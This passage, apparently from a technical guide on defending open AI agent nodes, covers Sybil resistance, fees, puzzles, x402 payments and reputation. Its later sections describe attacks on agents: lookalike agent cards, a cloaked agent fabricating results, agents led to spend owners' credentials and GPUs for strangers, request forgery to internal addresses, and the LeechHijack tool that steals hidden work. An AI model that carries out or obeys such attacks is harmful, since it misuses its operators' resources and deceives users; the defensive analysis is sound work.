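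The Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has adopted the proposal. It is meant to become a standard, but the version that Meunier and Major published on 1 September 2026 is still a draft. An operator who adopts it now should expect details to change.

### When the checks become the target

An attacker can make a node check signatures without having a key. It can fill the signature field with random bytes, and the node must run the check to reject them. If a check takes a tenth of a millisecond, which is plausible for a modern signature scheme, one processor core can do 10,000 a second. Each check therefore uses some compute, but much less than a model call.

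Fetching keys is riskier because the caller chooses the address. The server there may answer slowly, return an enormous file, or be a machine inside the operator's own network. If 20 requests a second each name a new address that never answers, and the node waits five seconds for each, then by Little's law it will have 100 fetches in progress at any time.

Meunier and Major recommend limiting the file size, the number of keys and the waiting time, and banning private network addresses. They also suggest merging simultaneous fetches for the same address and remembering a failed fetch for up to five minutes. Neither of these last two measures helps if the attacker invents a new subdomain for every request, so the node also needs an overall cap on key fetches. When an attack fills that cap, new strangers have to wait, but peers whose keys are in the cache still get through.

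Putting the cheapest checks first keeps most of a flood away from the expensive ones:

1. A proxy limits connections and requests from each network address.
2. The node refuses requests that are too large, malformed or expired, none of which takes any cryptography.
3. If the key is in the cache, the node checks the signature.
4. If not, it fetches the key within the cap and then checks.
5. It applies the peer's own limits, and only then creates a task and calls the model.

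Applying a peer's limits before checking its signature may save computation, but an attacker could then use up an honest peer's allowance just by naming its address. Meunier and Major forbid applying any policy to an address that the node has not yet verified. When a signature check fails, the node should count the failure against the network address that sent the request.

If a node cannot fetch a peer's key, it cannot tell whether the peer's signature is valid. The key server may be down, in which case every request from that operator fails at once. Meunier and Major suggest recording such requests as "unverified", separately from valid and invalid ones. An open node can serve them from the small allowance it gives anonymous callers.

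For peers that call often, the node can check one signature and then issue a session credential that takes less computation to verify. Anyone who steals the credential can also use it, so it should expire no later than the signature the node checked.

### Lookalike cards and hidden abilities

A node that delegates work becomes a caller and has to judge other agents' cards. Li and colleagues tested how well language models do this with the A2ASecBench benchmark. They gave each model a task and a list of agent cards, one genuine and the rest altered copies. Each copy differed in one detail, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, a higher version number or a different host.

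With ten copies in the list, several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, picked an altered card in an average of 82.0% of travel cases, 81.6% of healthcare cases and 82.8% of finance cases. In a version of the test built for ANP, the figure was 98%.

Those numbers need a baseline. A program that picks at random from eleven cards, only one of them genuine, fails 91% of the time. The comparison looks much the same for shorter lists:

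| Altered copies beside the genuine card | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate of a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

The models did about as well as guessing, which is unsurprising because nothing in a card's text marks it as the original. If one card gives version 1.0.0 and another gives 1.0.1, a reader without outside information can't know which is genuine. The failure rate also overstates how many tasks an attacker would capture. Of the nine alterations the paper lists, only changing the host would send the task to a different server.

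Ordinary code suits this problem better than a model does. It can convert lookalike letters to a common form, compare the host with the publisher's known domain, and verify the signature against a list of accepted signers. The benchmark includes a prompt that instructs the model to make such checks itself, but a model can't verify a signature just by reading it.

None of this exposes an agent whose genuine card leaves something out, which Li and colleagues call capability cloaking. They placed one cloaked agent in an otherwise honest system and compared its scores on ordinary tasks with those of the unmodified system. The system did not detect the cloaked agent in any trial. Its score fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

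The cloaked agent had instructions to inflate numbers by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and to label its output as fabricated. A system that misses such obvious signs probably has no component that checks results, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a careful check would work. A real attacker would avoid these signs and be harder to catch. A node can limit the damage by sending a delegated agent only the data the task needs and by testing the answer in code, for example against a plausible price range.

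### Open servers and stolen access

Many servers can be misused without a false identity because they don't require users to identify themselves. Ollama, a popular program for running open models, has no built-in login. By default it accepts requests only from programs on the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the network. Unless a firewall blocks access, anyone who finds the server can then run prompts on the owner's hardware.

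An exposed agent can do more harm than an exposed model because it can act. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, may have access to its owner's email and chat accounts. A stranger who reaches its control interface without logging in may be able to use those accounts.

Attackers can find such servers by scanning internet addresses for services that answer. Red Hat, a software company, warned in 2025 that serving an A2A agent card from an unusual address is not a security measure. The A2A Protocol's specification lets a node protect sensitive details by publishing a short public card and giving a fuller one only to callers that have logged in.

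Even when a server requires a login, attackers can steal the credentials. Security researchers call the theft of access to language models "LLMjacking". The thief may use the access or resell it, often through a proxy that forwards the buyers' requests. Resale is the reverse of a Sybil attack, because many parties appear as one trusted peer. The owner of the credentials pays for the requests, which appear in the node's log under the owner's identity.

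Two measures limit the loss. One is a spending cap on each credential. A stolen credential capped at $5 a day costs at most $150 if its owner takes 30 days to notice the theft, while an uncapped one can cost as much as the provider's quota allows. The other is to tie access to a private key that stays on the peer's machine, as mutual TLS and signed requests do. An attacker then can't gain access just by copying a string from a log or a public code repository, although one who controls the machine can still use the key.

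Limiting what each credential can do also helps. Red Hat pointed out that A2A leaves the node to decide what an authenticated caller may do, and warned that permissions tend to accumulate. An operator should start each new peer with access to one or two skills that use few resources, and add others only when there is a reason.

### Why one party can pose as many

The main theoretical result on false identities comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave the attack its name. Without a trusted authority, a node can judge new identities only by testing them itself or by relying on other peers to vouch for them. Douceur proved that both methods have serious limits.

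A node can show by its own tests that two identities are separate only if it sets them work that one party could not do alone, such as two heavy computations at the same moment. This runs into two problems:

- Resources are unequal. If an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest peer that the node accepts, it can pass as ρ peers. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of a phone can pass as 100 phones.
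- The node must test all identities at once. Otherwise the attacker passes the test under one name, frees its computers, and passes again under the next, without limit. Peers of an open node arrive at all hours, so the node can't test them together.

Storage is a partial exception. A node can ask a peer to store a large block of random data and demand pieces of it later, which ties up the peer's disk space for as long as the identity lasts. But an honest peer has to give up the same amount of space.

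Relying on other peers is no safer. Suppose a node accepts any newcomer that q accepted peers vouch for. An attacker that gets q identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with the resources of one ordinary peer can gain several identities if honest peers test newcomers at different times. It presents one identity to the first q peers, another to the next q, and so on. With 1,000 honest peers and q = 10, it gains 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest peers.

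Douceur concluded that, without an authority, a large network can rule out Sybil attacks only under unrealistic conditions. All parties would need nearly equal resources and would have to test all identities at the same time, and an identity would need more vouchers than there are faulty parties in the whole system.

The proofs are short and convincing, but they set a stricter standard than most nodes need. Douceur considered systems that give copies of data or work to several peers, where the copies are useless if one party holds them all. A node that serves strangers can tolerate some false identities, as long as each one requires more of the attacker's resources than the work it obtains is worth. Fees and puzzles are meant to increase the resources required directly.

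### Addresses, domains and organisations

Douceur also observed that systems without an explicit authority often depend on a hidden one. For example, a system that sets a limit per network address or domain name relies on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates both, and cannot control later changes to either. Douceur warned in 2002 that a privacy feature of IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, would undermine schemes that identify peers by address.

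Limiting requests from each IPv6 address is almost useless, because one home connection commonly gets at least 2^64 addresses (about 18 billion billion). A node should count requests from the whole block of addresses instead. Older IPv4 addresses are scarcer, but attackers can rent many of them through proxy services. Address limits also affect honest peers, because agents in one company or cloud data centre may share an address and use up each other's allowance. The IETF's *Rate-Limited Tokens* (2022) notes that clients that hide their address behind a proxy or VPN can also lose access to many services.

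Domain names are a better basis because each one costs roughly $10 a year, so a hundred cost $1,000. Whether that deters an attacker depends on how much free work the node gives away. An attacker who wants the work recovers the price of a domain in ten days if each new domain gets $1 of work a day, but pays $10 for $1 of computing if the allowance is given only once. An attacker who only wants to stop the node may still pay, so the node still needs a cap on the combined free work it gives all new domains.

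The node has to count registered domains, not subdomains, because a domain's owner can create subdomains for free. In Meunier and Major's protocol, two subdomains of the same domain count as different identities, and some ways of publishing keys allow any number of addresses on one host. However, some hosting platforms give each customer a subdomain. If a node counts such a platform as one peer, its customers share one allowance, and a single hostile customer can use it all up. Domain checks also exclude peers that have no domain, such as an agent on a phone.

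Verified organisations are the hardest kind of identity to fake. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but adds that someone must ensure that each party gets only one identity. In practice this takes manual or in-person checks, which are slow and costly. Company registration is only a partial substitute, since one owner can control several companies. Strictly requiring peers to belong to verified organisations also turns away students, hobbyists and new projects, which benefit most from an open network.

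Identification can harm honest peers in other ways. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) gives the examples of a government site that blocks bots tracking law enforcement, a housing site that blocks bots looking for discrimination, and a shop that blocks price-comparison bots. Each site could block these bots more precisely if every bot had to identify itself.

### Proving membership without giving a name

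Rescorla and Barnes propose a compromise in which the node finds out that somebody has vetted a peer, but not which peer it is. It works like this:

1. The peer registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks, for example, that it is a registered company, owns a domain or has paid $100. The anchor then issues a signed endorsement.
2. The peer contacts a node and sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one.
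3. The proof includes a code that is always the same for that endorsement, node and time period. If the code has appeared before, the node refuses to issue a second credential.
4. Otherwise the node issues an anonymous credential with a usage limit, and the peer uses it for later requests.

An attacker thus gets one allowance per period from each node for each endorsement it holds, although no node can identify it. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a bot can collect several credentials if registration is cheap and the checks are weak. The scheme therefore protects privacy but relies on the anchors to limit how easily an attacker can get identities.

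Anonymity also takes away some of the node's defences. The node can't block a particular peer, examine its past behaviour or give it a higher limit than other peers from the same anchor. If a hostile member gets in, the node can wait for that member's credential to expire or refuse everyone from the same anchor. Network addresses may still help identify the attacker, but they have the weaknesses already described.

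The proposal is less mature than signed requests. Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has had no significant security analysis. They add that the underlying protocol appears to leave the node's identity out of the code in step 3, which could prevent a peer from using one endorsement at several nodes. Even so, the working group set aside 40 minutes for each of the two proposals on the agenda for its July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026).

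Until such credentials are ready, an operator can sort unknown peers by the evidence of identity they provide. Callers without a verified identity might share one small pool of capacity, and those with a registered domain might get individual limits within a larger pool. Verified organisations could have a third pool with higher limits. An attacker who buys a hundred domains can fill the domain pool and crowd out honest peers there, but the other two pools keep working.

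## Fees, puzzles and reputation for unknown peers

Pools and caps limit the free work that strangers can take from a node, but they don't make a flood harder to send. An operator can make it harder by asking each unknown peer, before serving it, for money, computation, a credential from somebody who has vetted it, or a record of good behaviour.

### What a flood costs each side

Let c be what it costs the node to serve a request and p what it costs the sender to send one. A flood of N requests costs the attacker N × p and the node N × c, so flooding is cheap relative to the damage as long as p is far below c. If a request costs 5 cents to serve and 0.001 cents to send, every dollar the attacker spends costs the node's operator $5,000.

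A fee, a deposit and a puzzle change this ratio in different ways:

| The node asks for | Sender's cost per request | Node's loss per request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | p | c |
| A fee f | p + f | c − f |
| A deposit d, which the node keeps in a share q of hostile requests | p + q × d | c − q × d |
| A puzzle that costs w to solve and v to check | p + w | c + v |

A fee of 5 cents per task covers the node's whole cost, which ends the denial-of-wallet attack. An attacker can still deny service by buying all of the node's capacity, which costs $30 an hour if the node can complete 600 tasks an hour. But the operator now earns money from the flood, and can raise the price or rent more capacity.

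A deposit can be larger than a fee because honest peers get it back. Deposits work best against misuse that ordinary code can recognise. For example, an attacker can occupy all 200 slots of the node with a ten-minute timeout by opening 20 tasks a minute and leaving them half-open. If the node keeps a 1-cent deposit each time such a task times out, holding all the slots costs the attacker $12 an hour. Deposits work less well against a plausible request for an enormous report, because the node would have to judge the peer's intentions and would keep the money if it decided they were bad.

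### Why a flat fee fails

Suppose an ordinary task costs the node 2 cents and the node charges a fee of 5 cents. If a hostile task costs 82 cents, the average in the denial-of-wallet study, the node loses 77 cents, which wipes out its profit on 25 ordinary tasks. A fee of 82 cents would prevent the loss, but honest peers would pay 41 times what their tasks cost the node.

Flat fees are nevertheless common. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, examined a registry of services that agents can pay for automatically. They found up to 2,835 services that sold work of variable cost, such as research or code generation, and almost all of them charged a fixed price. The median price was 1 cent.

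Charging by the length of the answer is better but still misses the hidden reasoning. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the node anything from C_min to C_max, depending on how long the model reasoned first. If the node charges P for it, the lightest user pays P/C_min times the cost, and the heaviest user's work costs C_max/P times the payment. Multiplying the two gives

(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min

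whatever P is, so at least one of them is as large as the square root of C_max/C_min. If a 500-token answer can involve up to 7,500 hidden tokens at the same cost per token, the ratio is 16. The best compromise then overcharges the lightest user fourfold and recovers a quarter of the cost of the heaviest. Honest peers would notice, because Ling and colleagues report that 15% to 25% of natural prompts already cause more than a fivefold increase in reasoning.

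The result applies only to prices based on visible output. A node that counts its hidden tokens can charge for them with the reservations described earlier, though the peer has to trust the count.

### Proof of work

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that users pay with computation. Before using a shared resource, a user would have to compute a moderately hard function. The best-known version is hashcash, which relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a fixed-length string of seemingly random bits. Adapted to a node, it works like this:

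1. The node sends the peer a random challenge and a difficulty k.
2. The peer combines the challenge with its request and a counter, and hashes the result. It tries one counter after another until the hash begins with k zero bits.
3. The peer sends the request with the successful counter.
4. The node checks it with a single hash, and only then sets aside resources for the task.

Each try succeeds with probability 1/2^k, so the peer needs about 2^k tries. At k = 24 that is about 17 million tries, which take 1.7 seconds on a machine that computes 10 million hashes a second, and each extra bit doubles the time. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes the last step as the essence of client puzzles, which protect servers from floods of connections. The node can sign challenges instead of storing them, as with SYN cookies, but it has to store used solutions until they expire.

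The main objection comes from Laurie and Clayton (2004), who calculated in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* how hard a puzzle would have to be to stop spam. They first considered spammers who buy their own computers. If spam earned 0.1 cents a message, as it once had, each puzzle would need to take 43 seconds to make spamming unprofitable.

But spammers can also use other people's computers, whose owners pay for the electricity. If spammers had a million hijacked machines, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each message would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. The average honest machine sent about 60 messages a day, well under this limit, but in records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than four times the average in a day. Many people also turn on their computers only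 when they want to send something. Applied by the hour, the limit would have affected 13% of senders.

Puzzles protect a model even less effectively than they protect email, because a task costs much more to process than an email. If a processor core rents for 4 cents an hour, a ten-second puzzle costs an attacker about 0.01 cents. A puzzle that cost the attacker 5 cents, the price of running one task, would take 75 minutes to solve, and no honest peer would accept that. An attacker with 10,000 stolen machines could solve 1,000 ten-second puzzles a second without paying for the computing.

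A short puzzle can still protect the steps before the model runs that use few resources, such as fetching a stranger's keys, particularly if the node requires it only under heavy load. The node could also set easier puzzles for peers with a good record. Laurie and Clayton expected such hybrid schemes to be complex and fragile, but a node that already keeps records for each peer has most of what the scheme requires. Phones solve most puzzles much more slowly than servers do. Puzzles that depend on memory speed narrow the gap, to a factor of four in one design that Laurie and Clayton cite.

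Website operators have revived proof of work against AI crawlers. A program called Anubis makes visitors compute hashes before they can enter a site. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) notes that Anubis's documentation recommends combining proof of work with stronger methods such as fingerprinting, which identifies software by its technical traits. At the same rental price, one-second puzzles for a million pages would cost a crawler about $11. That may deter a crawler that gains almost nothing from each page, but it would not deter an attacker who wants to cost a node $50,000 by sending it a million agent tasks that each cost 5 cents to run.

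### Payment per request

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced x402 in May 2025 to let programs pay for individual web requests. The protocol takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a status code that web standards had reserved for decades. A typical payment proceeds as follows:

1. The peer sends a request, and the node replies with status 402, a price and an address to pay.
2. The peer signs an authorisation for that amount and sends the request again.
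3. The node passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and the peer's balance.
4. The node does the work.
5. The facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain, and the node releases the result when the payment has gone through.

The peer needs a funded wallet but no account with the node, which suits an open network. Most payments use USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. L402 works similarly over Bitcoin's Lightning network, and *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) describes it as one of the earliest such schemes. Stripe, Google and Visa have since backed their own agent payment protocols.

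Agents already make many such payments. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. FintecDaily's Chinese-language article *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports that 87% of them were between 0.01 and 10 cents, and that calls to language models were the largest category. There may be far fewer independent buyers than these totals suggest. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a commercial dashboard, attributes 87% of the agent payments it tracks to 446 addresses.

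### Who pays for the payment

Each blockchain transaction has a fee, and in x402 the facilitator normally pays it. In *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured about $202,000 in fees on roughly 120 million transactions, an average of 0.17 cents. This average is 17 times the smallest payments in the Chainalysis range. Whether an operator pays for the check depends on the facilitator, because some charge for their service and others absorb the fees.

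An attacker can exploit this arrangement by submitting payments that will fail, since the blockchain charges for those too. Of the 15 facilitators that Wang and colleagues tested, 14 didn't reliably filter out payments that were worthless or couldn't go through. On Base, about 2% of transactions failed, and 57 senders accounted for more than a million failures in which the authorisation had already been used or cancelled. Attackers may have been replaying old payments, but faulty retry loops would leave the same trace. The failures wasted only about $5,800 in total, so the problem is modest so far. An outage at a node's facilitator is a greater risk, because 93% of the servers in the study used only one.

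### When the payment or the work fails

In the usual x402 sequence, the node works before it gets paid, which a peer can exploit. Ling and colleagues tested this on a live AI service with a scheme that lets a peer authorise spending up to a maximum. They authorised 1 cent and sent 50 requests at once. Each request passed the check because no payment for the others had yet reached the blockchain. The service answered all 50, but only four payments went through. In a separate test, disconnecting after 500 tokens avoided payment every time, because the service charged only when an answer was complete.

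Some servers also accept the same payment repeatedly. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, obtained 248 responses for one payment on a live service. Reuse was far more limited in a more careful setup that used Coinbase's own facilitator. When Ling and colleagues sent 20 copies of a payment through it at once, they got a second response in 6% of rounds and never a third. A node can prevent this by recording each payment as used before it starts the work, under a lock like the one for shared budgets.

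The sequence also determines who loses when the work itself fails. If the node collects payment only for successful tasks, a peer can submit tasks that fail after expensive computation. If it collects first, an honest peer may pay for nothing, and x402 has no chargebacks. Ling and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- The node holds back the answer until the payment has gone through. A peer that doesn't pay gets nothing, although the node has still done the work.
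- An escrow contract holds the maximum price, pays the node for what it used and refunds the rest. This protects the node's costs but takes extra transactions.
- The node charges at checkpoints while it writes, and stops when a payment fails.
- The node reserves capacity with the facilitator before it starts, and refuses the task if the payment could not be processed in time.

For checkpoints, the operator has to choose an interval of Δ tokens. If an answer has T tokens, each checkpoint costs k, and each token is worth π, then the checkpoints cost T × k/Δ and an interrupted answer loses at most Δ × π. The sum is smallest at

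Δ = √(T × k / π)

With a 2,500-token answer worth 0.25 cents and the average blockchain fee of 0.17 cents, the best interval between checkpoints is about 2,060 tokens. The checkpoint fees and the possible loss then total 0.41 cents, more than the answer is worth. Blockchain checkpoints therefore make sense only for expensive tasks. For cheap ones, a peer can deposit a dollar in one transaction and let the node deduct the price of each task from the balance, but the peer then risks losing up to a dollar to a node it doesn't know.

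### Limits without names

An x402 payment leaves a public record on the blockchain, and the payment can also contain the address of the resource, a description and a reason for the purchase. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't require the server or the facilitator to delete these details.

Anonymous credentials avoid the trail by means of blind signatures, which let an issuer sign something without seeing it. In the RSA signature scheme, the issuer has a public exponent e and a private exponent d, and all arithmetic is modulo a public number n. It works as follows:

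1. The peer chooses a random message m and a random number r, and sends m × r^e to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the peer may have a credential, raises the number to the power d, and returns m^d × r.
3. The peer divides by r, which leaves m^d, a valid signature on m.

The issuer never saw m, so it can't recognise the credential when the peer uses it. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard from 2024, builds on this idea. An attester vouches for the client, an issuer signs single-use passes, and the client gives the node one pass per request. The node only has to check that the signature is valid and that the pass hasn't been used before.

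Basic passes limit how many requests a client can make in total, but an attacker can save them up and use them all on one node. The IETF draft *Rate-Limited Tokens* adds a limit for each site and splits the identifying information between two parties. The attester can identify the client but receives only a disguised label for the site, while the issuer can identify the site and its limit but not the client. The attester counts the client's requests under each label and refuses any above the limit. If the attester and the issuer share their records, the client loses its privacy.

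Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proposed using blind signatures to give each person exactly one lasting pseudonym per community. Unlike single-use passes, a pseudonym lets others see how its owner has behaved. There must be only one issuer, or competing issuers must tell each other whom they have served, since otherwise a person could get a pseudonym from each. Friedman and Resnick suggested auctioning the right to be the sole issuer, with a fixed fee for users and regular audits.

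An agent network has no such issuer, and "one per person" is harder to apply because one operator may legitimately run a thousand agents. A node that accepts credentials from five independent issuers should therefore assume an attacker can get five allowances.

### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

Reputation lets a node set limits according to a peer's past behaviour. In GossipSub, a protocol that spreads messages through peer-to-peer networks such as Ethereum's, each node scores its neighbours from its own observations. A neighbour gains points for staying connected and for being the first to deliver new messages. It loses points for sharing a network address with too many other peers and for sending invalid messages, with a penalty that grows with the square of the number of invalid messages. Old events gradually count for less. As a neighbour's score falls below successive thresholds,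 the node stops exchanging some kinds of traffic with it and finally ignores it.

Nodes don't share these scores, so nobody can inflate them with false praise. An agent node could keep similar scores for unpaid tasks, abandoned half-open tasks and failed signature checks. GossipSub can test whether a message is valid, but hostile tasks would be harder to score because they can look legitimate. A peer with a negative score can also return under a new name and start at zero.

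Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem with a repeated game. In each round, random pairs of players choose whether to cooperate. Both get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if neither does, while a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 and the partner loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, the players can sustain almost complete cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round, but if names are free, a cheat can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer.

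The players could respond by punishing everyone after any offence, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for all. A more robust solution is to make newcomers pay their dues, by letting established players take advantage of them at first. A cheat who changes names then has to pay again. Average welfare under this arrangement, relative to full cooperation, is

1 − α / (2 − α)

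With 10% turnover per round the loss is about 5%, and with 20% it is 11%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does appreciably better. Honest newcomers bear this loss, and it rises with turnover, which may be high on an open agent network.

A peer should gain less by abusing a newcomer's allowance than it would spend on getting a new name and earning good treatment again. If names are free, newcomers must either get little or pay. In Friedman and Resnick's analysis, payment is better because dues that benefit others waste less than simply giving newcomers less. An established peer can also misuse the trust it has earned, so its free allowance should be worth less than what it would spend to rebuild its record.

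Entry fees are an explicit form of dues, but they affect people unequally. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a dollar matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones. A fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating then keeps the poor out.

### Bought and faked ratings

A node could learn about strangers faster by using other nodes' ratings, but ratings are easy to distort even among real people. Friedman and Resnick mention an eBay buyer who, after a mix-up, received a refund larger than the purchase price and a request not to leave a negative comment. On an open network, an attacker can also create its own raters. Requiring proof of purchase helps little, because the attacker can pay itself and lose only the transaction fee. At 0.17 cents per transaction, a thousand fake purchases cost $1.70, or nothing if the facilitator covers the fees.

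Current agent ratings offer little protection against this. Ten addresses wrote 38% of the 817,827 ratings that ASPERN had read, and 89% of the rated agents had only one rater. These figures don't prove fraud, because a few monitoring services that test many agents could produce the same pattern.

Service directories have a similar weakness. In tests by Li, Wang and Wang, one service with a carefully written description attracted 71.8% of agents' traffic, and a group of five false identities attracted 60.2%. A node that delegates work should therefore rely mostly on its own experience and count ratings only from parties it has reason to trust.

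### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Cost to an attacker | Cost to an honest newcomer | Privacy | Dependence on a central party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for actual use | About the cost of the work it causes | The same price for its own work, plus a funded wallet | Poor on a public blockchain | A facilitator, and the issuer of the currency |
| Deposit | The deposit, if the node detects the misuse | Money tied up, and the risk of losing it unfairly | As for payment | Somebody has to judge misuse |
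| Puzzle | Almost nothing with stolen machines | Seconds of delay, longer on a phone | Good | None |
| Anonymous credential | Whatever it takes to get past the issuer again | One registration | Good, if attester and issuer don't share records | An issuer that the node trusts |
| The node's own records | A new name, and the dues that come with it | Low limits or extra charges at first | The node can link a peer's requests | None |
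| Shared ratings | The price of fake raters | Slow acceptance elsewhere | Behaviour becomes public | Often a registry |

Payment for actual use is the only one of these that covers the cost of the model, so it suits expensive tasks best. It shuts out peers without a wallet, but an operator can still serve them by offering a small free allowance in exchange for an anonymous credential or, under heavy load, a solved puzzle.

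No scheme in the table reliably stops a compromised peer, because it can pay from its owner's wallet and use its owner's good record. Like holders of other credentials, peers that pay therefore need spending caps, preferably ones their owners can set.

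## Hijacking a node through the content of a request

A peer that pays its fees and stays within its limits can still do harm through the content of its requests. The node's model reads each request and chooses the actions, so a peer that can steer the model can use whatever the agent can access.

### Why the job is also untrusted text

An agent that summarises a web page for its owner takes instructions from the owner and needs only facts from the page. Any instruction in the page is therefore suspect, and the agent can ignore it and still write the summary.

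A node can't apply this rule to a peer's message, because the message contains the node's task. A travel node that ignored every instruction from strangers would never search for a hotel. It has to follow some of the peer's instructions and refuse others, even though they all arrive in one text from one sender. Which ones it should follow depends on what the operator wants, and the node can't reliably learn that from the message.

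*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if it makes the model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. This test works well for web pages but is less reliable on an open node, where the attacker may have written the request and a harmful call can be exactly what the "user" asked for. The paper also distinguishes prompt injection, where a third party plants the text, from jailbreaks, where the user is the adversary. A hostile peer can do both, since it writes the request and can attach a file or link with further instructions.

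An operator therefore needs two boundaries, one that protects the operator from the peer and another that protects an honest peer's task from hostile text in the documents and tool results the node reads. Much of the research on prompt injection deals only with the second.

### Borrowing the node's tools and credentials

Models have become fairly good at keeping secrets when asked for them outright, but they are much worse at noticing that a stranger is using those secrets through them. In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, with 900 attack prompts in simulated environments. The prompts targeted six kinds of resource, including graphics processors, login credentials, budgets and private documents.

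Attacks that asked the agent for a resource or for direct control of it succeeded in 3.4% to 7.6% of cases, depending on the model. The success rate rose to between 70.0% and 89.6% when the attacker instead asked the agent to use the same resource on the attacker's behalf. GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, from 5.6% to 89.6%.

The team also tried this on its own agents in real services. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an outsider asked an agent to run a model evaluation. The agent ran it using its owner's paid model access and returned the results without revealing the access key. In a group chat on Lark, a workplace messenger, another agent trained a model for an outsider on its owner's graphics processors.

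Both requests would have been fine if the owner had made them. The success rates were high partly because the unmodified assistant had no added rule about who could use what, and even a more intelligent assistant would need one.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model is cautious. Gemini-3.5-Flash withstood the most attacks, about 30%, but it refused or gave another safety response in only 4.8% of those cases. In most of them, it never used the resource. Such a model could become easier to hijack as it gets better at its work.

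### Links that lead inside the operator's network

An A2A message can contain a link to a file, and a peer can point that link at a machine that only the node can reach. This is request forgery, an old problem for web servers:

1. The peer sends an ordinary-looking task with a link to an internal address.
2. The agent opens the link as it would any attachment.
3. The internal machine answers, because the request comes from inside the network.
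4. The agent includes the contents in its reply to the peer.

Internal pages may need no login because their owners assume outsiders can't reach them. Many cloud providers also run an internal metadata service where a server can get its own credentials, so one careless download can expose them.

Li and colleagues tested this attack in A2ASecBench by planting a marker string at an internal address and counting a success if the string came back to the attacker. On the official A2A samples, the attack succeeded every time in all three domains. With NVIDIA's guardrail in front, it still succeeded in 37% of travel cases, 23% of healthcare cases and 48% of finance cases.

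The guardrail had done far worse against half-open tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to obvious patterns, such as an internal address in the request. An attacker can avoid those patterns by using a public domain name that resolves to an internal address or a harmless-looking page that redirects to one, and a filter that checks only the message can't detect either.

Ordinary code can check the connection itself. It looks up the hostname, refuses private and metadata addresses, and connects to the exact address it checked, so that a second lookup can't return a different one. It repeats the check after every redirect and never attaches the node's own credentials.

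A list of allowed hosts is stricter. It also stops a fooled agent from sending data out in a link to the attacker's server. But honest peers often keep their files on hosts that aren't on the list. A2A lets them send the contents inside the message instead, subject to the node's size limits. An allowed host can still serve hostile text to the model.

In the benchmark, a host agent passed the attacker's request, including the link, to a remote agent with access to the internal address. Security engineers call such a host a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to carry out somebody else's request. Li and colleagues recommend instructing the host to reject internal addresses. That may help, but it relies on the host's model. The host also can't know every private address in somebody else's network, so the node that opens the link has to check it.

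Harmful content can also come back in a response. In another of the benchmark's attacks, a malicious agent returned a document containing a script meant to run in the user's browser. The samples passed on every such document, and the guardrail let through 91% to 94%. The test counted deliveries and didn't require the script to run. An operator who reads task results in a browser dashboard should have the dashboard display them as plain text or strip out anything executable.

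### Work that nobody ordered

A peer that wants free computing can often just ask for it. Hiding the request is useful when the victim would otherwise refuse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, built a tool that gets an agent to do extra work in the middle of somebody else's task. The attacker publishes the tool, and the agent's owner installs it because it does what it promises. The theft then takes two calls:

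1. The agent calls the tool. The tool computes the correct result but holds it back, fetches a question from the attacker's server and returns that instead.
2. The agent treats the question as part of its task and works out an answer.
3. The agent calls the tool again. The tool sends the answer to the attacker and releases the correct result from the first call.

The user's task then continues, and the user usually gets a normal answer. The attack needs no permission beyond those the tool already has.

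The team reports an average success rate of 77.25% for DeepSeek-V3.1 across three agent set-ups, where success means correctly answering a question from a standard knowledge test. The model's published score on that test is 87.1%, so the attacker got work of nearly normal quality. Success rates for other models ranged from 75.6% for GPT-4o to 43.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All of these models are now old. The questions were also short, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could steal long, multi-step work this way.

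Each stolen answer used, on average, 18.62% as many tokens as an ordinary task, mostly because the model had to process its context again. Running time rose by about 3%. Agents' token use varies so much between runs that a single theft stayed within the normal range for every type of tool tested. With browser tools, the attacker could have repeated it eight times before the total stood out.

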